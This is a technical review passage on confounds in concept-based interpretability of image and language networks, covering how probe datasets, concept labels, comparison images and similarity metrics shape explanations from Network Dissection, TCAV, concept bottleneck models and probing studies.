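# Methodological confounds in evaluating concept-based interpretability methods

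## How concept-based explanations are made, and what shapes them besides the model

A neural network that classifies photographs takes in pixel values, puts them through many layers of arithmetic and gives a score to each class it has learned. The numbers in the middle layers, called activations, mean little to people. Concept-based interpretability methods describe what the network does in familiar terms, such as "this unit responds to beds" or "that prediction depends on stripes". A concept is any property with a human name, whether an object (bed), a part (wing), a colour, a material or a texture (striped). The best-known alternative is the saliency map, which shades the pixels that mattered for one prediction but leaves the viewer to guess why they mattered. A saliency map covers a single picture, whereas a concept explanation can describe how the network treats a whole class.

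Researchers need more than the network to produce a concept-based explanation, because someone has to define what "bed" or "striped" means. They usually do this with images that people have labelled. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) divides concept-based models into supervised ones, which learn from human concept labels, and unsupervised ones, which form their own concepts that people must then interpret. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few active features out of many, also work without labels. Supervised concepts get their names from the labelled data and are also shaped by that data's peculiarities.

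### One explanation from start to finish

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example using a ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, trained on the Places365 dataset to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The network classified one photograph as a bedroom. The explanation is a list of weights for 37 concepts, including +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table, +1.3 for sky, −1.3 for a sofa and −1.0 for a drinking glass.

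The weights come from a second set of images, the probe dataset, in which people have marked the concepts. This set is usually different from the network's training data. The researcher runs the trained network on every probe image, records the class it predicts, and fits a simple formula that predicts this class from the concepts marked in the image.

A person then reads the explanation by adding the weights of the concepts present in the image. For a hypothetical photograph with a bed, a windowpane, a cushion and a chair, the sum for "bedroom" is 4.2 + 0.8 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 4.6, leaving aside any constant term. Repeating the sum for the other classes, each with its own weights, shows which class scores highest under the explanation.

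This procedure does not examine the network's internals. Sky is not part of a bedroom, but it may have received weight because many bedrooms in the probe images have windows. The fit shows only that, given the other labels, "sky" was positively associated with the answer "bedroom" in those images. It does not show whether the network responds to sky at all.

### Where the labelled images come from

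Labeling concepts pixel by pixel is slow, so researchers reuse existing labeled datasets. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, researchers have chosen probe datasets based on little besides the availability of labels. Several of the standard probe datasets were originally built for other purposes.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, built ADE20K for scene parsing, the task of dividing a picture into named regions. A single expert annotator outlined and named the contents of about 25,000 images, adding names as new things turned up. Six months later the same person relabelled 61 of them, and on average 82.4% of the pixels got the same label as before. Some of the differences came from carelessness about edges or small objects, and some came from naming, since a big car could be a "car" one time and a "truck" the next. Two outside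 annotators labelled 20 images and disagreed with the expert on 58.5% and 75% of the pixels. For the annotator with the lower figure, most of the disagreement came from objects left unlabelled.

The Pascal labels originated in a contest to detect 20 kinds of object. *The Role of Context for Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation* (Mottaghi, Chen and colleagues, 2014) labelled every pixel of 10,103 contest images to study how surroundings help detection. The dataset's page, *pascal context*, lists dogs in 1,204 images, beds in 120, sinks in 24, bathtubs in 5 and toilets in 2. If these images are used to explain why a network answers "bathroom", the explanation is unlikely to include toilets, even if the network responds to them.

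Broden, by contrast, was made for explaining networks. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled it from ADE, two sets of Pascal labels, a collection of materials and a collection of textures, and labelled the colour of every pixel automatically. They merged synonyms, ignored words such as "left" and "top", and kept only labels with at least ten images. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) gives the resulting total as 1,197 concepts. Coverage is very uneven, with an average of 38 images per scene label and 59,250 per colour label. Broden is still in use, and Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) took 148 object concepts from it for *Probing the Probes*.

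CUB, the usual dataset for birds, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) presents it as a benchmark for telling species apart and locating body parts. Its 312 yes-or-no attributes, which cover features such as belly colour, come from an online tool for identifying birds, and the paper cautions that such annotations are more error-prone and subjective than class labels. CUB suits concept research because each image is labelled with both a species and a list of attributes. However, Caltech warns that CUB's images overlap with ImageNet, a common training set, so a network's pretraining may have included CUB test images.

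### Four procedures

The bedroom weights come from a sparse logistic regression. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, write it out. Let $A(x_i)$ be the list of zeros and ones that marks which concepts image $x_i$ contains, and $\hat y_i$ the class that the network predicts for it. The weights $W_A$ solve

$$\min_{W_A}\ \sum_i \mathrm{CrossEntropy}\big(\hat y_i,\,W_A^{\top}A(x_i)\big)+\lambda\lVert W_A\rVert_1 .$$

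The first term grows when the formula gives a low probability to the network's prediction. The second term penalizes the total size of the weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero, so a larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter explanation. The target is the network's prediction, even when it differs from the true class.

When the 365 scenes were grouped into indoor and outdoor, the regression kept six of the 112 available ADE20k concepts (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling), and these reproduced 95.7% of the network's predictions. *ELUDE* also fitted a linear layer to the network's own features on the same images. This reached 97.7%, which the paper treats as the upper limit for any explanation built on that probe dataset. With 16 groups of scenes, the concepts reproduced 46.2% of predictions and the linear layer 78.0%. The concepts matched 99.0% of the "home/hotel" predictions but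 none of the "mountains/desert/sky" ones, possibly because ADE20k has far more pictures of some scenes than of others.

Network Dissection explains single units inside the network. A unit in a convolutional layer produces a coarse map of where in the image it responds. Bau and colleagues find, for each unit $k$, the level $T_k$ that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. They enlarge the map to the size of the image and keep the area above $T_k$ as a mask $M_k(x)$. Then they compare it with the area $L_c(x)$ that annotators marked as concept $c$:

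$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

This ratio, intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The sums run over images that have at least one label of the same category as $c$. A unit counts as a detector of $c$ if the ratio is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, the highest-scoring one becomes the unit's label.

That threshold is lenient. Suppose a unit's mask covers 1,000 pixels, the concept covers 3,000, and they share 200. The score is 200/3,800, or about 0.053, so the unit counts as a "detector" even though four fifths of its mask lies outside the concept. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. They also concede that the method depends on the dataset, because a unit that responds to something missing from Broden gets a low score even if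 its meaning is clear to a person.

TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, works with directions instead of units. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, define a concept by examples, say thirty photographs of striped things, and set random photographs against them. They record the activations $f_l(x)$ at some layer $l$ and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector (CAV) $v_C^l$ is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side. The next step is to ask whether a small push in that direction would raise the network's score $h_{l,k}$ for a class $k$, such as zebra:

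$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C^l .$$

The TCAV score is the share of images of the class for which this directional derivative is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l}=\frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x\in X_k}\mathbf{1}\big[S_{C,k,l}(x)>0\big],$$

where $X_k$ is the set of those images and the bracketed term is 1 if the derivative is positive and 0 if not.

If the derivative is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8. Only the sign matters, so a barely positive derivative counts as much as a large positive one.

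Any two sets of images, even random ones, yield a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the vector many times, typically 500, against fresh random images, and keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This test removes directions that are just noise, but a direction that reliably tracks something that accompanies stripes can still pass.

In a concept bottleneck model (CBM) the explanation is part of the network. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the prediction into $\hat y=f(g(x))$: $g$ turns the image into concept scores and $f$ turns those scores, and nothing else, into the class. For knee x-rays the concepts were ten clinical variables such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space; for birds they were 112 of the CUB attributes. One can train $f$ on the true concept labels, or on the scores that a finished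 $g$ puts out, or train both parts together:

$$\min_{f,g}\ \sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),c_{ij}\big)\Big].$$

Here $L_Y$ penalises errors about the class $y_i$, $L_{C_j}$ penalises errors about the $j$-th concept label $c_{ij}$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept errors. The model is attractive because users can intervene on its concept scores. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can change that score and see how the diagnosis changes.

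Changing the concept-labelled data used to train a concept bottleneck model (CBM) produces a different model, whereas changing the probe dataset in the other three procedures changes only the description of the network. Koh and colleagues treat accuracy on held-out concept labels as evidence that a CBM's scores measure the concepts they are named after, but acknowledge in a footnote that a model can score well by relying on spurious correlations if the validation set is skewed.

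### What counts as a confound

An explanation depends on at least five things: the model, the method, the probe dataset, the list of concepts and, once someone has to act on it, the reader. Conclusions tend to mention only the model or the method, as in "the network relies on beds" or "method A explains networks better than method B". A confound is anything outside the model or method under study that changes the result and could be mistaken for an effect of that model or method.

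Here is an invented case. One team tests method A on dataset 1 and reports that its explanations reproduce 80% of a network's answers. Another team tests method B on dataset 2 and reports 65%. A looks better by 15 points. Now suppose that someone fills in the two missing combinations:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 80% | 60% |
| Method B | 85% | 65% |

B is better by five points on each dataset. Dataset 1 is 20 points easier, and in the original comparison that difference looked like an advantage for A. If B had scored 70% on dataset 1, A would have won on one dataset and B on the other, so there would be no general ranking. The two original numbers are compatible with both cases.

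An explanation can depend on its dataset and still be sound, as long as the claim includes that dependence. The claim that six ADE20k concepts reproduce 95.7% of a network's indoor-outdoor answers on ADE20k images is fine. Restating it as "the network tells indoors from outdoors by sky, floor and trees" is a problem because it leaves out the dataset, which still affects the answer. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that before inferring anything about a network's workings, researchers should ask how much of the interpretation comes from how they measured. All the paper's other principles rest on this one. Its examples extend well beyond concepts to methods such as activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another to see what changes. The results can differ depending on how the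 researcher corrupts the input and which metric records the effect.

*Overlooked Factors*, a 2022 preprint that later work cites as a 2023 paper, identified three neglected influences on concept-based explanations: the choice of probe dataset, the learnability of the concepts (how well a model can predict them from the available data) and the capability of the human reader. To test the effect of the dataset, Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same ResNet18 scene classifier with 19,733 images from ADE20k and then with 10,103 from Pascal, using the logistic regression, Network Dissection and CAVs. To study learnability, they examined Broden and CUB concepts. To study human capability, they recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

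The design limits how far the findings generalize. The team tested each method on only one kind of model, because it lacked other labelled data. It used scene classifiers for most methods and a CUB bird classifier for the bottleneck. In the dataset experiment, "TCAV" refers to the concept vectors, which the team compared directly. Two different vectors could still give similar TCAV scores, since the score depends only on the sign of the derivative.

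### Present, used, understood

Even when all five inputs are controlled, it can be unclear whether a result shows that a concept is present in the activations, that the network uses it, or that people can understand the explanation. The network may not use a concept that is present in its activations, and even if it does, the explanation may not make sense to anyone.

The standard test for whether a concept is present is the linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts the concept from the activations. It is unrelated to the probe dataset. Early work on language models showed that a probe's success is little evidence that the model uses the concept. In controlled tests, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could extract a property with high accuracy even when the task did not require it. Hu and colleagues point to a parallel in human vision, where an object's category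 can be decoded from much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) found that the information probes can decode from an image network does not always match what affects its answer. The study trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles, from one to ten per image, until it made no errors. This type of network represents an image as a grid of patches, each with its own vector or "token", plus a summary token used to predict the class. In the final layers, probes recovered the total count from the object tokens with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those tokens with tokens from another image did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly on the object tokens, but replacing one could change the answer from one object to two.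 Probes could decode the count from the summary token by the middle layers, but that token affected the answer only near the final layer.

Some of this follows from the architecture. After tokens exchange information for the last time, nothing in an object token can reach the output. The probe doesn't reveal this, so its results aren't reliable evidence that the network uses the information. The experiment shows that a probe can detect information the network doesn't use, but it covered only one small counting network and 20 sets of altered images, so it gives little evidence of how often this happens.

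Testing whether a model uses a property requires changing something in the model. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the representation and measures the effect on behaviour. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* notes that if accuracy survives the removal, the task did not need the property, but that a drop in accuracy does not show the property was important. An unchanged answer also does not show that the network had been ignoring the property. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that when researchers disable part of a language model, later parts can partly compensate.

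The four procedures differ in how closely they measure whether the model uses a concept. Network Dissection measures presence rather than use, as Bau and colleagues showed by rotating the activations of one layer, which mixed its 256 units together. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, although a network that undoes the rotation in its next step gives exactly the same outputs. The logistic regression measures only the association between human labels and answers, so it tests neither presence nor use directly. The TCAV score comes closer to use, since it estimates how the output would respond to a change along the concept vector, but it inherits any fault in that vector. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues distinguish two such faults. The concept may not be linearly available in the activations, which shows up as low probe accuracy, or the probe may have learned a correlated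 feature, in which case accuracy can stay high and the fault can go unnoticed.

A CBM predicts the class from its concept scores, so it uses them by design, but it can be unclear what the scores mean. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) describes a score that predicts well but isn't grounded in the part of the bird it is named after. If someone inspects the beak and corrects such a score, the new value means something different from what the classifier learned the score to mean.

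Measuring how well people understand an explanation requires human participants, and the result again depends on the task they are given. Bau and colleagues tested whether labels fit images by showing raters the image patches that most strongly activated a unit and asking whether a phrase described them. For the interpretable units of the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by humans. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave participants a harder task, in which they had to find the listed concepts in a photograph and then say which class the network chose. The study used only photographs on which the explanation, given the correct concept labels, agreed with the network, so a participant who found every concept and followed the scores would always reach the network's answer.

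## How the choice of probe dataset changes the explanation

An explanation that described only the network would stay roughly the same with a different set of labelled photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by explaining the same scene classifier with ADE20k and then with Pascal. They used 60% of each dataset to fit the explanations, 20% to tune them and 20% to test them. Both datasets label objects and their parts, so the comparison involves the same kinds of concept.

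### One network, two sets of photographs

For the logistic regression, the team picked ten scene classes at random and listed the concepts with the largest weights. Five of the ten look like this:

| Scene class | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
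| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

For eight of the ten classes, the two lists share exactly one concept, and for the other two they share none. These counts exaggerate the disagreement a little, because a concept ranked fifth on one list could be sixth on the other, and "shelf" and "shelves" count as different concepts. Still, for the same network, "dog" is a top concept for corn fields with Pascal but not with ADE20k, so the weight on "dog" must come partly from the Pascal photographs.

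In the Network Dissection experiment, 123 units (neurons) in the network's last feature layer passed the 0.04 threshold on both datasets. Some got nearly the same label from both, such as unit 9, which was labeled "plant" with ADE20k and "potted plant" with Pascal. Others got very different labels, such as unit 239, which was labeled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. The paper's main text reports 60 units with very different labels, but its appendix lists 69.

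Perhaps such a unit responds to both pool tables and horses, and each dataset reveals only one of these responses. To check, Ramaswamy and colleagues also scored each of the 69 units on the label it had received from the other dataset. Only seven responded strongly to both concepts, including unit 383, which scored 0.069 for "bed" and 0.064 for "curtain" on ADE20k.

This check is unreliable when the two datasets use different names for the same concept. Nine of the 69 units got the label "bus" with Pascal, and all nine score 0.0 for "bus" on ADE20k. But ADE20k labels buses "autobus", and units 345 and 386 received that label from it. The same goes for "airplane", "potted plant" and "train", which ADE20k calls "plane", "plant" and "railroad train". These four Pascal labels account for 20 of the 69 units. "TV monitor", which also scores 0.0 on ADE20k every time, accounts for another seven.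 For these 27 units, the zero probably comes from mismatched names, so the check cannot rule out that they respond to both concepts.

Names do not explain every case, though. Both datasets have many objects labelled "chair", yet unit 185 scored 0.077 for "chair" on ADE20k and only 0.011 on Pascal, where its label was "horse".

For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues used each dataset to train a classifier for each of 32 concepts on the 512 features of the network's penultimate layer. Mean AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it (50% is guessing), was 92.0% on ADE20k and 88.1% on Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept pointed in very different directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, averaged 0.087 according to the paper's table. The text gives the average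 as 0.078, but this is probably the median, since the 32 values in the supplement have a mean of about 0.087 and a median of 0.078.

These similarities are low, but higher than chance would produce. The cosine between two random directions in 512 dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{512}$, or about 0.044. A single value of 0.078 would be unremarkable, but 29 of the 32 values are positive, and 14 are more than two standard deviations above zero, where we would expect fewer than one by chance. The highest value, 0.267 for "ceiling", is six standard deviations above zero. The vectors from the two datasets are therefore related, though nearly orthogonal.

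### Why the photographs matter

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the datasets' contents do, including how often each concept appears. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images (about 1,200) and 0.5% of ADE20k images (about 100). After the split, about 60 ADE20k photographs with dogs were available for fitting the regression, spread over as many as 365 predicted scenes. Few of them, if any, would be predicted corn fields, so the penalty on weights favours leaving the weight for "dog" at zero. Pascal supplied more than 700 dog photographs for fitting, so a handful of dogs in open fields may have been enough to produce a nonzero weight.

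Base rates affect Network Dissection too, because a unit's mask always covers 0.5% of the positions in the dataset. Suppose a unit responds only to horses, and horses fill 0.01% of the pixels. Even if the mask covers every horse completely, the overlap score cannot exceed 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, which is half the threshold, so the unit doesn't get the label "horse". In a dataset with many more horses, the same unit would pass easily. This may be what happened with unit 185, since horses could have filled most of its mask on Pascal and left little room for chairs.

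Rare concepts also make any score less certain. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give bounds on how far a score measured on a probe dataset can lie from its true value. For AUC, with $n$ images, a base rate of $\rho$ and a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)\,n}} .$$

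With $\delta$ = 0.05 and the figures for dogs, the bound is 0.14 on ADE20k and 0.04 on Pascal, although ADE20k has almost twice as many images. The bound assumes that the probe images are a random sample from the population of interest. It covers sampling error within one dataset, but not the effect of switching to another.

*Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) reports that explanations of the same model vary with the probe dataset. It argues that a method should report how uncertain each concept's importance is, because nobody can confidently estimate the importance of a concept that the probe images lack. Without that uncertainty estimate, a reader could mistake a concept missing from the probe images for one that is unimportant to the model.

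Two datasets can also have very different images under the same label. Pascal images labelled "bedroom" tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room in view, whereas those in ADE20k show whole bedrooms. Pascal's tree farm images include people, unlike ADE20k's. These differences matter even when base rates are similar. Chairs appear in 16.7% of ADE20k images and 13.5% of Pascal images, yet the two "chair" vectors have a cosine of only 0.034, well below the average for the 32 concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not separate the effect of base rates from that of image content. One could do so by removing Pascal images until its base rates matched those of ADE20k, then repeating the comparison.

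### What a low cosine similarity shows

Two vectors at right angles can still rank images in almost the same order, so the low cosines do not necessarily mean that the explanations differ, although Ramaswamy and colleagues interpret them as a sign of this.

Take a network with only two features, each with a variance of 1, and let their correlation across images be 0.95. One dataset gives the concept vector $u=(1,0)$ and the other gives $v=(0,1)$. Their cosine is 0. But $u$ scores an image by its first feature and $v$ by its second, and these nearly always rise and fall together. If the features are normally distributed, the two vectors put about 90% of all pairs of images in the same order. A cosine weighted by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features picks this up:

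$$\cos_\Sigma(u,v)=\frac{u^\top\Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}}=\frac{0.95}{1\cdot 1}=0.95 .$$

Research on language models suggests that this is a practical problem. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to tell true statements from false ones in a model whose activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 100 of them. Two probes can differ in the other dimensions without any effect on their scores, but these differences lower the ordinary cosine between them. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. In a follow-up, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) extended the comparison to 24 datasets and three models. The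 weighted cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in every condition, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%.

Neither paper covers image networks. The follow-up shows that the relationship weakens when one class is much rarer than the other, as is usual for concepts in ADE20k and Pascal.

Dissimilar vectors sometimes fail to transfer, but a low cosine alone does not show whether two vectors work on the same tasks. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found that classifiers trained to detect correct answers on different tasks had little similarity and did not work on each other's tasks. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found that most pairs of "correctness" directions from different question sets had cosines below 0.17. Yet a direction fitted on one set of science questions improved results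 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 4.8 to 12.9 percentage points in three models, though it made results worse in some other cases.

For the scene classifier, one could test whether the two "chair" vectors are interchangeable for recognising chairs by ranking Pascal images with the ADE20k vector, computing the AUC against Pascal's own labels, and then doing the same in the other direction. The vectors are interchangeable if the AUC stays near 90%, regardless of their cosine similarity, but not if it falls towards 50%. Ramaswamy and colleagues report each vector's AUC only on the dataset that produced it.

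Even a failed transfer would not prove that the network represents chairs in two unrelated ways. In the truthfulness study by Ying and colleagues, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements did little better than guessing on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so a direction that worked for every dataset existed, even though training on a single dataset had not found it. The equivalent test for images would be to train one "chair" vector on ADE20k and Pascal combined.

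The objection to the cosine is limited, however, because a TCAV score depends on the derivative along the concept vector, not on how the vector ranks images. In the two-feature example, suppose the class score rises by 1 for each unit of the first feature and falls by 0.5 for each unit of the second. The derivative is then 1 along $u$ and −0.5 along $v$, so $u$ gives a TCAV score of 1 and $v$ a score of 0, even though both rank images almost identically. Ramaswamy and colleagues took their vectors from the penultimate layer, where every TCAV score is 0 or 1 because only a linear step remains before the class scores and the derivative is the same for every image. Vectors that recognise the same images can therefore give different TCAV scores, so testing whether the choice of dataset changes the scores requires computing them with both vectors on the same images.

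### The last-layer ceiling test

In their appendix, Ramaswamy and colleagues compare probe datasets using an upper limit set by a linear layer fitted to the network's own features. *ELUDE* uses the same kind of limit.

1. Run the network on the probe images and record the class it predicts for each.
2. Throw away the network's last layer, the linear step that turns features into class scores, and keep everything before it.
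3. Train a new last layer on the probe images, with the recorded predictions as the target.
4. Measure how often the new layer gives the same answer as the original network.

The new layer matched 63.7% of the scene classifier's predictions on Pascal and 75.7% on ADE20k. The match rate was 89.3% for the bird model on the CUB test set, where the probe images resemble the training images.

The new layer could in principle score perfectly, because the discarded layer was also linear and reproduces the predictions exactly. If it scores lower, the probe images did not contain enough information to recover the old layer. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that its score is a strict upper bound on how much of the model any explanation from that dataset can capture. A concept explanation is more limited than the new layer because it uses only a list of labelled objects rather than the network's own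 features.

The word "strict" is too strong. The new layer for the scene classifier has 512 weights for each of 365 classes, and if the test used the usual 60% split, there were about 6,000 Pascal images to train them on, or fewer than 17 per class on average. An explanation that uses a short list of concepts has far fewer weights and might generalise better from so little data. The number is a useful benchmark for a concept explanation, but it is not a mathematical upper limit.

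Dataset size also complicates the comparison. Ramaswamy and colleagues take the gap between 63.7% and 75.7% as a sign that ADE20k is closer to Places365, but ADE20k also has nearly twice as many images, which alone would help the new layer. The bird model's task differs again because it has fewer classes to predict. Repeating the test on a random half of ADE20k and an equally large sample of fresh Places365 images would show how much of the gap comes from the kind of photograph.

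The test measures only agreement with the network's predictions, not whether the network uses the concepts in an explanation. The figure also does not show whether a Network Dissection label is right, since those labels are not meant to reproduce predictions.

### Neurons whose meaning changed with the text

A similar problem turned up in language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, by picking a neuron in its final layer and reading the ten sentences that activated it most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora, a question-and-answer website, were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia were about events on particular dates, and those from novels were about characters taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of cases and pockets. Each source alone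 would have given a researcher a clear and convincing account of the neuron, but the three accounts would have differed.

The team then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences drawn from four corpora. Two people judged each set without knowing whether it contained top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for 25 neurons, and in 14% of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested 33 random directions in the activation space, and both annotators found patterns in 82% of the sets for those directions.

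They propose three causes. First, the corpora occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in any direction come from a different region for each corpus. Second, BERT puts similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences at the far end of almost any direction are likely to resemble one another. Third, people readily see patterns, some much more than others. One annotator found patterns in about half of the cases, while another found more than one per case.

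About 2% of neuron-word pairs showed a trend in all four corpora, with the word becoming steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. This is far more than chance would produce. Within any single corpus, 23% to 30% of pairs showed such a trend, so most of the trends did not hold in all four.

Later work gives another reason to distrust a single label. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a report on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, found that 50 randomly chosen neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. Features from a sparse autoencoder were easier to interpret. If neuron 221 also responds in several unrelated contexts, each corpus may have revealed a real part of what it does, and the mistake was to treat one part as the whole. This cannot be the only explanation, because the top sentences also show a pattern for random directions,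 which do not correspond to any neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the BERT study gives no confidence intervals, but accepts its main point that a convincing description does not distinguish a neuron from a random direction.

Some researchers now mix examples from several sources. *NeuronScope* (2026) draws its examples from both chatbot conversations and web pages, and allows a neuron to have several concepts. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses The Pile, a collection of many smaller text datasets, and studies neurons that promote one particular next word, which are more likely to behave consistently. It acknowledges that the illusion could return if all the top examples came from one part of the collection. Pooling the sources is therefore weaker than examining each one separately, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did.

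### Whether to match the training data

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset whose distribution is similar to that of the network's training data. The best direct evidence for this comes from *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), which labelled the output units of a network trained on ImageNet. Each of these units stands for one class, so its correct label is the class name. Oikarinen and Weng chose labels from 20,000 common words and measured how close each was in meaning to the class name. The average similarity was 0.53 when the probe dataset was ImageNet's validation images, 0.39 when it was Broden, and 0.37 when it was CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

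This supports the recommendation, but the reason may be coverage rather than similarity of distribution. ImageNet's validation set has pictures of every class the network was trained to recognize, and the other two datasets do not. When Oikarinen and Weng added all of Broden to the ImageNet images, the mixture resembled the training data less, yet the score barely changed, from 0.526 to 0.523. The score seems to depend most on whether the probe images include the things the network responds to, which a dataset can do without copying the training data's proportions.

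Ramaswamy and colleagues also conclude that an explanation can only be used for images from the same distribution as the probe dataset. The scene classifier results do not quite support "only", since by the appendix's count 54 of the 123 units kept the same or a very similar label, and "bed" was a top concept for bedrooms with both probe datasets. But the caution is sound, and it sometimes conflicts with the advice to match the training data. Suppose a company runs the scene classifier on customers' holiday photos, which are full of people and pets. An explanation based on images like the training data would describe how the network behaves on pictures the company does not have. Pascal might be the better choice, and "dog" as a top concept for corn fields might help the company predict which photos the network will label as corn fields.

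Researchers may also deliberately choose unfamiliar data to separate features that occur together in the training data. Yan and colleagues give the example of a chest x-ray model with a neuron that supposedly detects cloudy areas in the lung but actually responds to markings particular to one hospital. If most pneumonia cases in the training data come from that hospital, the markings and cloudy lungs will appear together in the training data and in any probe dataset that resembles it. Images from other hospitals would show cloudy lungs without those markings.

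Ying and colleagues built a dataset to test whether their truthfulness probes tracked truth or what the user expects. The two normally coincide, so the researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, which made false statements the expected ones. Probes that had worked well on ordinary statements dropped to an AUC of about 0.55. Test data similar to the ordinary statements would not have revealed this problem.

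## How comparison examples and correlated features change a concept vector

ADE20k and Pascal produced different "chair" vectors for the same network, but the vector also varies within a single dataset. The comparison photographs used to train a CAV are usually chosen at random, and choosing different ones changes the vector. The vector also reflects anything else that is common in the concept photographs and rare in the comparison photographs, such as the road under a car.

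### New random images, new score

A researcher who tests the same network for the concept "stripes" twice may get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. The first score suggests that stripes favour "zebra", and the second suggests that they have no consistent effect. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) worked out how this spread depends on the number $N$ of random images in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. They hold the concept images fixed because labelled examples are scarce, while random images are easy to get.

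For vectors from logistic regression, they prove that

$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N-\beta_\infty)\;\to\;\mathcal N(0,\Sigma),$$

where $\beta_N$ is the vector computed with $N$ random images and $\beta_\infty$ is the vector it settles on as $N$ grows. The total variance of the vector is therefore roughly proportional to $1/N$, so ten times as many random images should leave a tenth of the variance. The proof assumes that such a limit exists. The limit itself still depends on the particular concept images, so extra random images cannot correct a bad set of those.

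To test this, Wenkmann and Garreau drew 50 random sets at each of several sizes from 10 to 300 and fitted the curve $a/N+b$ to the measured variance. These are their fits for texture concepts such as "striped" at an intermediate layer of ResNet50, a 50-layer image network, with the values the curves imply at both ends:

| How the vector is computed | Fitted variance | At N = 10 | At N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
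| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Linear support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

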